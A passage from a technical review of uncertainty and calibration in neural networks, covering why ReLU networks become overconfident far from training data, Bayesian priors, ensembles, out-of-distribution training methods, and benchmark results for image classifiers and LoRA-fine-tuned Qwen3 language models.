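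These random amounts average to zero in a linear model but not in a ReLU network, because ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones. For example, suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 1 on a familiar image, and its weight for a black pixel has a standard normal posterior. If the pixel's value changes from 0 to 10, the unit's average activation rises to about 4.5. In a network trained with an L2 penalty, the weight is zero and the activation stays at 1.

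To test this on real networks, Izmailov and colleagues sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, a Bayesian residual network was more than five percentage points more accurate than a MAP network. But on the most heavily pixelated images, it was only 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the MAP network. When they trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and tested them on house numbers, the Bayesian versions were almost 20 points less accurate than the MAP versions. As the theory predicts, added noise was especially damaging, because it breaks linear relations between pixels that rotations and similar transformations are more likely to preserve.

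These results concern accuracy, so they do not show whether the Bayesian networks became less confident. A network that is wrong more often but outputs a flat distribution may still be useful as a warning system.

To fix this, Izmailov and colleagues proposed the EmpCov prior, which gives the first-layer weights a variance of αs² + ε along each principal direction of the data. Here s² is the variance of the inputs along that direction, α is a scaling factor and ε is a small constant. This keeps weights close to zero in directions where the training inputs don't vary. The prior made Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on several distribution shifts. But it works much as weight decay does, by making the network insensitive to those unvaried directions, so the network would again not respond to the pressure sensor that read zero throughout training.

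### The prior over functions decides

A prior on weights implies a prior on functions, because each draw of the weights gives one function. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayesian inference has no built-in connection to out-of-distribution detection, and that any success at it comes from this prior on functions. They give the example of a model that allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Once enough data from a small region have ruled out h, the model is certain of g everywhere.

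A ReLU network without biases has a similar problem, because multiplying its input by 1,000 multiplies its output by 1,000. If the network has one input, a single noiseless training point at x = 1 fixes the function for all positive x. Exact Bayesian inference then gives zero variance at x = 1,000, whatever the prior on the weights. At x = −1,000, where the training point may provide no information, the variance is very large.

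Gaussian processes show what a suitable prior needs. D'Angelo and Henning write the variance at a new input x as

k(x, x) − Σ_i β_i(x) k(x, x_i),

where the x_i are the training inputs and the coefficients β_i depend on x and the training inputs. With a squared exponential kernel, the first term is constant and the second resembles an estimate of how densely the training data cover the area around x. The variance is therefore high wherever data are sparse. With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, the first term grows with the input, and the researchers found no sign that k measures distance.

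They compared these kernels on two clusters of points in a plane. The squared exponential kernel's uncertainty followed the clusters closely, and the ReLU kernel's followed them less closely. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved much like their infinite counterparts, so approximate inference was not the main problem. Networks with cosine activations have a kernel close to the squared exponential and gave nearly the same uncertainty. Foong and colleagues found that exact ReLU posteriors are less certain between clusters than at them, but this is a weaker property than following the density of the data everywhere.

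For images, D'Angelo and Henning give an example with two MNIST digits and an infinitely wide ReLU network. The most uncertain digit in the test set had a much higher variance than the least uncertain picture of clothing. Because they compared the two extremes, the example shows that the ranking can fail but not how often.

The variance of the weight prior matters too. In another small regression, D'Angelo and Henning compared a prior whose variance shrinks as the layer gets wider with one whose variance does not. Both fitted the data, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different. A weight decay chosen for test accuracy is therefore hard to interpret as a belief about unfamiliar inputs. Some methods choose a weight prior to match a desired prior on functions, but they need a list or region of inputs on which to match it, which makes them similar to training on OOD data.

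D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalisation can conflict with high OOD uncertainty. They fitted periodic data with a squared exponential kernel and with a periodic one. The periodic kernel halved the test error, from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty stayed low far outside the data. That confidence is justified if the pattern continues, and a prior that makes the model uncertain there leaves out some of what is known about the pattern.

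Exact averaging can also leave too much uncertainty on familiar inputs. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) restricted the inner layers to a finite list of weight settings, which makes the posterior predictive distribution an exact mixture of Gaussians. When they constructed lists in which every setting explained the training data equally well, the settings still made different predictions at new inputs. This disagreement did not shrink as the number of examples, input dimensions and hidden units grew in proportion.

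A Laplace approximation around one of these settings would miss the disagreement between them. But the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the extra uncertainty was not caused by unfamiliar inputs. The result also depends on a specially constructed prior. With inner weights drawn from an ordinary Gaussian, Fisher and Marzouk saw some signs that predictions become more certain with more data.

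### Why ensemble members disagree

The members of a deep ensemble fit the same training labels, but away from the training data their predictions can still depend on their random starting weights. As an input is scaled up, each member of a ReLU ensemble eventually assigns almost all probability to one class, so the average confidence approaches the share of members that agree on the most common prediction. This share is 0.7 if seven of ten members predict "plus" and 1 if all ten do, so an ensemble doesn't guarantee that confidence stays below 1.

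Ensemble members disagree only if training leaves them with different functions. The penalised loss in the two-point example has only one minimum, so after enough training every member has a weight of 1.63, and the ensemble is as certain at x = 1,000 as a single network. Deep networks can settle in different minima, but the loss does not reward them for disagreeing on unfamiliar inputs.

Weight decay can gradually remove the disagreement that random initialization creates. Suppose the classifier with an unused second input has that input's initial weight drawn from a standard normal distribution. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, a large ensemble gives these average predictions at (1, 1000).

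| Training steps | Share of the second weight left | Average probability of "plus" |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 61% | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.7% | 0.82 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost none | 0.998 |

After 10,000 steps, the members are split almost evenly, as an ignorance prior would suggest. After a million, they all agree, although the second input was zero in every training example. Li and colleagues found something similar in transformers, where weight decay made separate runs more likely to follow the same rule. The effect also has a benefit. Izmailov and colleagues explain the accuracy of ensembles on corrupted images by treating the members as approximate MAP solutions, which ignore changes in directions that did not vary in the training data.

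Early stopping without decay preserves the disagreement. The earlier runs that stopped at t = 5, for example, averaged 0.50 at (1, 1000). But its size depends on the scale of the starting weights, which practitioners normally choose to make training stable. With starting weights a thousand times smaller, the average would be 0.86.

Training each member on a different random resample of the data does not solve the problem. Osband and colleagues point out that this bootstrap has no source of uncertainty beyond the observed data. In the regression with nine identical examples, every resample is the same, so every penalised member predicts 1.8 at (1, 3) and the variance of their predictions is zero.

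Their remedy is to give member k a fixed random function p_k, called a randomised prior function, and to train only a second function f_k. The member's prediction is f_k(x) + p_k(x). During training, f_k learns to cancel p_k and fit the targets where there are data, but nothing forces it to do so elsewhere.

Linear regression shows how well this can work. Let p_k have weights a₁ and a₂ drawn from a standard normal distribution, add fresh unit-variance noise to each of the nine targets, and train f_k with an L2 penalty. The member's total weights are then

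w₁ = 1.8 + 0.9e + 0.1a₁ and w₂ = a₂,

where e is the average of the nine added noise values and has variance 1/9. Across members, w₁ has a variance of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 and w₂ has a variance of 1, exactly as in the true posterior. At (1, 3), the members' predictions therefore have the correct variance of 9.1.

This result depends on the L2 penalty, which sets the second weight of f_k to zero and so leaves the member with its own random a₂. In an ordinary ensemble, the same penalty pulls every member towards the same function. Weight decay can therefore help an ensemble represent ignorance if each member decays towards a different random function.

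Osband and colleagues proved that their approach is efficient for linear models, but for nonlinear networks they rely on examples and experiments. The random function also has to vary in a suitable way far from the data. If it is a ReLU network, both it and the trained part grow with the input, so the ensemble members may still agree along some rays.

### Writing ignorance into training

Instead of hoping that a weight prior leads to wide predictions, we can ask for them in the loss. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reliable Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Neural Networks Using Noise Contrastive Priors*, observe that a standard normal prior on weights acts much like weight decay and can lead to unforeseen behaviour on OOD inputs. Their noise contrastive prior adds random noise to each training input and trains the network to give a wide distribution there. The loss is

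(KL divergence of the model from the data, at training inputs) + γ × (KL divergence of the model from a wide distribution, at noisy inputs),

where γ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term penalises narrow predictions heavily. For example, let the wide distribution for a face be an age of 60 ± 20. A prediction of 60 ± 5 costs 6.1 nats, while 60 ± 40 costs only 0.3. In their Bayesian version, the wide distribution applies to the uncertain mean, so the network can still report noise in the labels separately. They found that they could then drop the penalty that pulls the weights towards their prior.

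In a regression with data in two narrow bands, an ordinary network and a Bayesian one with a standard normal prior were both overconfident outside the bands. Hafner and colleagues' noise contrastive prior corrected this. However, the method trains only on inputs near the edge of the data, and they hypothesise that the uncertainty will spread outwards from there. One version trains an extra output to recognise noisy inputs. Because that output comes from a piecewise affine network, it also becomes nearly certain far from the data along most rays, and nothing guarantees that it will classify those distant inputs as unfamiliar.

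Outlier Exposure trains on real images from other sources instead of noise, adding a term to the cross-entropy that rewards uniform predictions on these outliers. Hein and colleagues proposed a related method that trains for low confidence on noise. Both methods can lower confidence on inputs like the outliers or noise used in training, but they leave the network piecewise affine, so the far-field theorem still applies. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-dimensional example in which the confidence of a network trained with Outlier Exposure first fell outside the data and then became high again further out.

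A stronger guarantee requires changing the form of the model. Meinke and Hein combined a classifier with a model of how common each input is, and proved that the predictions become uniform far from the data. Rashid and colleagues object that modelling the inputs is harder than classifying them. Their own method, PreLoad, adds one class for unfamiliar inputs, with the logit

z = Σ_j u_j φ_j(x)² + b,

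where the φ_j are the last-layer features and every u_j is positive. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, while this one grows with their squares. For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues proved that the extra class has the highest probability far enough along almost every ray. For other networks, they proved only that no ordinary class reaches a probability of 1 in the limit, which would still allow 0.99.

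The guarantee does not fix the distance at which the extra class becomes the most probable. Suppose we add a class with the logit 0.1x² − 5 to the two-point classifier with w = 1.63. The classifier still gives "plus" a probability of 0.99999 at x = 10, but it gives the extra class 0.91 at x = 20. PreLoad learns u_j and b from a set of OOD examples, so this distance depends on which examples the developer supplies.

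The squared features also help less with images that are unfamiliar in content or style. Kang and colleagues found that such images often produce shorter feature vectors, which make the extra logit smaller. The extra class can still have the largest logit if b is high enough, because the ordinary logits shrink too, but the proof does not cover this case. How well PreLoad detects such images depends on how closely its OOD training examples resemble them.

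## Benchmarks comparing regularised single networks with dropout sampling, Bayesian methods and ensembles

On shifted test data, averaging predictions over several weight settings usually gives better-calibrated probabilities than a single regularised network. Temperature scaling often gives much of the same improvement, but it divides all the logits by the same constant, so it can do little to single out unfamiliar inputs. The benchmarks rarely vary the regulariser, so they are better evidence about averaging than about weight decay, dropout or early stopping.

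Most of these benchmarks report the expected calibration error (ECE) and the negative log-likelihood (NLL). The NLL is the average cross-entropy loss on the test examples, so lower is better.

A low ECE can be misleading on its own. If ten classes are equally common, a model that always gives each class a probability of 0.1 is right 10% of the time with 10% confidence, so its ECE is zero. Its NLL of log 10, or 2.30, shows that it has learned nothing about individual inputs. A high NLL can also mislead, because a few very confident mistakes can dominate it. An example whose correct label is given a probability of one in a million has an NLL of 13.8 nats.

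### Corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for these benchmarks in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five strengths. MC dropout averaged 128 passes, the ensemble had ten members, and temperature scaling used a constant fitted to uncorrupted validation images. The table gives the median over the corrupted test sets and, for ECE, also the upper quartile.

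| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, upper quartile | CIFAR-10 NLL, median | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet NLL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 1.12 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 2.91 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.87 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 2.84 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.77 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 3.05 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.65 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 2.45 |

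Ensembles did best overall, and their advantage grew with corruption severity. Temperature scaling, which fits a single constant to familiar images, accounted for less of the ensemble's gain on harder tests. It achieved 87% of the ensemble's reduction in ECE at the CIFAR-10 median but only 61% at the upper quartile, and 43% and 32% respectively on ImageNet. Some of the remaining gain comes from the ensemble's higher accuracy rather than from more cautious predictions.

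MC dropout had a lower ECE than the single network on ImageNet but a higher NLL. Its confidence matched its accuracy better, but it gave the correct class a lower log-probability on average. Using dropout only before the last layer did not help on CIFAR-10, where the median ECE was 0.136.

The ranking also depended on the dataset. Variational inference, which learns a mean and a variance for each weight, did best on strongly rotated or shifted MNIST digits but was hard to get working on ImageNet. On 37 million online advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues created shift by replacing category codes with random ones. The ensemble's median ECE was then 0.100, no better than the single network's 0.097, although its NLL was lower, at 0.55 compared with 0.79. Temperature scaling made both measures worse.

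Inputs from entirely new classes have no correct label, so ECE and NLL do not apply. Ovadia and colleagues instead measured entropy and how often confident predictions were right. When they showed the CIFAR-10 networks images of house numbers from SVHN, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of any method, which is consistent with it lowering confidence uniformly.

In a more demanding test on DNA sequences, the networks learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria and then received a mixture of sequences from those classes and 60 unknown ones. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

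### Fine-tuned language models on familiar questions

Recent comparisons mostly concern fine-tuning, because averaging over all the weights of a large language model takes too much computation. They usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction BA, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. B and A are thin matrices, together called an adapter, and their product has low rank, often 8.

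Here, weight decay pulls predictions towards those of the pretrained model rather than towards a flat prediction, because shrinking A and B to zero removes the correction. Whether the resulting predictions are cautious depends on the pretrained model.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied the Laplace approximation to the adapters of LLaMA2-7B, an older model with 7 billion weights. They chose the prior's strength from the training data, without a validation set. They report much better calibration on six common-sense reasoning tasks than with standard fine-tuning.

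Measurements of the models every 1,000 steps give some evidence about early stopping. Laplace still appeared to help at the step where the standard model performed best, so stopping there would probably not have removed the need for it.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, made the comparison most relevant to regularisation. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with and without a weight decay of 0.01, and compared both with:

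- temperature scaling
- MC dropout with a rate of 0.1 in the adapters
- ensembles of ten adapters
- the Laplace approximation
- BLoB, which learns a mean and a variance for each weight in A
- ScalaBL, which does the same for only a few numbers per layer
- TFB, which adds random noise to an adapter after training

The next table gives the ECE for Qwen3-8B on Winogrande, a set of two-choice sentence-completion questions that comes with training sets of several sizes. All runs took 5,000 steps with four examples per step, so the number of passes is 20,000 divided by the size of the training set.

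| Training examples | Passes over the data | No decay | Weight decay | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 125 | 0.264 | 0.259 | 0.132 | 0.252 | 0.126 |
| 640 | 31 | 0.227 | 0.222 | 0.126 | 0.198 | 0.108 |
| 2,558 | 8 | 0.170 | 0.173 | 0.103 | 0.119 | 0.066 |
| 10,234 | 2 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

Weight decay made almost no difference, perhaps because it was so mild. In common implementations of AdamW, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. At a learning rate of 0.0001, for example, a decay of 0.01 would remove only 0.5% of a weight over 5,000 steps. The result therefore applies only to a customary setting, and stronger decay might still help.

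Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods are most useful with small training sets. But training made 125 passes over the smallest set and only two over the largest, so early stopping might have removed part of the overconfidence seen with the smallest set. A run on 160 examples that stopped after two passes would have separated the effect of training set size from that of the number of passes.

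The single adapter was severely overconfident when trained on 160 or 640 examples. With 640, it chose the right answer 76% of the time, but its NLL was 2.61. Giving both choices a probability of 0.5 every time would have scored 0.69. The NLL was 0.58 with temperature scaling and 0.61 with BLoB.

However, temperature scaling had access to more data. For Winogrande, Samplawski and colleagues built a validation set of 30,164 labelled examples, almost 50 times the 640 used for training. Fitting a single constant does not take that many, but someone with only a few hundred labels would have to set some aside, which Laplace does not require.

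### The same models on shifted tests

To test distribution shift, Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned language models on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested them on harder subjects from MMLU. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. Both datasets have four options per question, so assigning equal probability to each option would give an NLL of 1.39.

| Method | ECE, OpenBookQA | ECE, MMLU physics | NLL, OpenBookQA | NLL, MMLU physics |
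|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 0.056 | 0.310 | 0.35 | 1.69 |
| Weight decay | 0.057 | 0.302 | 0.34 | 1.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| MC dropout | 0.060 | 0.319 | 0.36 | 1.75 |
| Ensemble | 0.057 | 0.282 | 0.29 | 1.47 |
| Laplace | 0.071 | 0.121 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| BLoB | 0.033 | 0.223 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| ScalaBL | 0.026 | 0.219 | 0.21 | 1.04 |
| TFB | 0.041 | 0.238 | 0.27 | 1.29 |

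With weight decay, accuracy fell from 93% on the familiar questions to 58% on physics. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell much less, from about 98% to 88%. Assigning equal probability to every answer would have given a lower NLL on physics.

Weight decay sometimes appeared to help more. It lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's ECE on physics from 0.256 to 0.211, but its ECE on chemistry rose from 0.210 to 0.220, so these results do not show a consistent benefit.

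MC dropout did no better than the single adapter, unlike in the image benchmark. One likely reason is that the masks dropped only 10% of the inputs to the small correction BA and left the frozen network unchanged.

Laplace had the lowest ECE on physics, but it also tends to lower confidence on familiar questions. On ARC-Easy, another science test, the 14-billion-parameter model with Laplace was 97% accurate but had an ECE of 0.408. At that accuracy, such a high ECE means the model was underconfident, with an average confidence of at most 0.62. It is therefore hard to tell how much of Laplace's good result under shift is a specific response to unfamiliar questions rather than a general lowering of confidence.

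Vision-language models gave a similar result on images. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on yes-or-no questions about medical scans, then added increasing random noise to the scans. At the highest noise level, the models trained with weight decay and those trained without it still had low entropy on the questions they got wrong. Laplace, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB had much higher entropy, but temperature scaling was competitive with them.

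With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how inputs rank by confidence, so a method can score well on this test without getting better at recognising noisy scans. A more informative test would compare confidence on noisy and clean scans, for instance with the AUROC.

Another experiment trained models on logic problems written as formulas and tested them on the same kind of problem drawn as circuits. For the smallest model, accuracy fell from 85% to about 62%. The ECE was 0.126 without weight decay, 0.115 with it, 0.079 for BLoB and 0.135 for the ensemble, the highest of all the methods. Averaging over separately trained adapters therefore does not guarantee better calibration under distribution shift.

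### One larger network instead of an ensemble

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that a larger single network can match the benefits of an ensemble on out-of-distribution data. They found that disagreement between ensemble members on such data was closely related to how much a larger single network improved on a smaller one, and did not meaningfully improve uncertainty estimates. An ensemble's performance under shift also depended strongly on its performance on familiar data.

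The second finding can be reconciled with the 2019 benchmark, in which better calibration on familiar images usually did not carry over to shifted ones. That benchmark included methods such as temperature scaling, which improves calibration on familiar images but not accuracy, whereas Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with larger networks, both of which also improve accuracy.

Ovadia and colleagues had already tested whether size alone explained their results. They doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks, but neither accuracy nor calibration improved under medium or strong corruption. This counts against size as the sole explanation, although the larger networks still had fewer weights than the ensemble. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, because most layers then have twice as many inputs and outputs, whereas the ensemble had ten times as many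 weights as one network. Minderer and colleagues' results on newer image classifiers also suggest that size is not the whole explanation.

The Qwen3 results give a more recent, though indirect, comparison. All the models in this table had adapters trained on OpenBookQA without weight decay.

| Base model size | Single, ECE on OpenBookQA | Single, ECE on physics | Ensemble, ECE on physics |
|---|---|---|---|
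| 0.6 billion | 0.209 | 0.379 | 0.352 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.105 | 0.256 | 0.236 |
| 4 billion | 0.073 | 0.285 | 0.276 |
| 8 billion | 0.056 | 0.310 | 0.282 |
| 14 billion | 0.046 | 0.274 | 0.182 |

Calibration improved steadily with model size on familiar questions, but showed no clear improvement on physics above 1.7 billion parameters. However, the ensemble's advantage was also small at most sizes. These results do not refute Abe and colleagues, because the models differ in pretraining as well as size, and ECE ignores the larger models' higher accuracy.

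Disagreement may still be useful for deciding which examples to label. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly added ten more. The methods that average over weights chose examples on which their predictions disagreed, while the single models chose those with the highest entropy. All the averaging methods except Laplace reached a lower NLL than the single models. The lower NLL could come from better calibration as well as better choices of examples, so this result does not show how much the disagreement contributed.

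The dispute also concerns only moderate shift. Making a network larger does not prevent overconfidence on inputs scaled far beyond the training data, because the far-field theorem applies to ReLU networks of any finite width.

### Separating the regulariser from the averaging

When methods differ in several ways at once, ranking them does not isolate the effect of a regulariser. Ovadia and colleagues compared a network trained without dropout with one that used dropout both in training and at test time. The improvement may have come partly from training with dropout and partly from averaging predictions over dropout masks. Also testing the second network with dropout turned off would have separated these effects.

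TFB and Laplace isolate the effect of averaging better, because both start from a finished adapter and leave its central weights unchanged. For Qwen3-8B on physics, TFB lowered the ECE from 0.310 to 0.238. However, TFB is designed to add as much uncertainty as the training data allow. It uses the largest amount of noise that barely worsens the fit to those data, rather than taking the amount from a weight prior.

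BLoB averages predictions, but it also trains with random noise in the weights and penalises departures from a standard normal distribution. Its advantage over a model with weight decay could therefore come from the averaging, the noise or the stronger penalty.

The ensembles in the 2026 benchmark may also have had members that were weaker than the single-adapter baseline. On a task of identifying which formula produced a graph, the ensemble based on Qwen3-VL-8B had an NLL of 0.132, compared with 0.092 for a single adapter. Because −log is convex, the NLL of an averaged prediction can never exceed the average NLL of the members, so the ensemble's members must have been worse on average than the separately trained adapters. The gap in NLL was much larger than the variation between repeated runs, and it also appeared with the two smaller vision-language models. The comparison may therefore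 understate what an ensemble of equally good adapters would achieve.

None of these benchmarks uses inputs far in scale, so they cannot test the theoretical cap that averaging puts on confidence there.

### What the improvements cost

The next table lists the resources each method needs and its effect on calibration. The percentages compare each method's expected calibration error (ECE) with that of a single network. They use the median over corrupted images and, for Qwen3-8B, the physics results.

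| Method | Networks or adapters trained | Passes per prediction | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.01 | 1 | 1 | – | – | −3% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | −61% | −29% | −45% |
| MC dropout | 1 | 128 for images, 10 for text | −73% | −58% | +3% |
| Ensemble | 10 | 10 | −71% | −69% | −9% |
| Laplace | 1 | 1, plus derivatives | – | – | −61% |
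| BLoB | 1 | 10 | – | – | −28% |
| ScalaBL | 1 | 10 | – | – | −29% |
| TFB | 1 | 10 | – | – | −23% |

Ovadia and colleagues found that an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one, and that MC dropout improved less with each extra pass beyond about five.

LoRA greatly reduces training compute and storage. Yang and colleagues used only about 6 million adapter weights for a model with 7 billion weights, so ten adapters would add less than 1% to the model's size. In the 2026 benchmark, a typical training run took between 5 and 20 minutes. Prediction still takes a lot of compute because each sample needs a pass through the whole model. Laplace avoids the repeated passes, but Samplawski and colleagues found it was still slower than a single model and its memory use grew steeply with model size.

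Newer methods aim to reduce this overhead. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a training overhead of about 20% over ordinary LoRA, with reductions of up to 84% in ECE and 76% in NLL. Simpler methods sometimes come close to these best-case results. For the smallest Qwen3 model on the harder ARC questions, temperature scaling reduced ECE by 77% and NLL by 73% with no extra passes. Samplawski and colleagues therefore recommend collecting a validation set and using temperature scaling when the main aim is a well-calibrated classifier.
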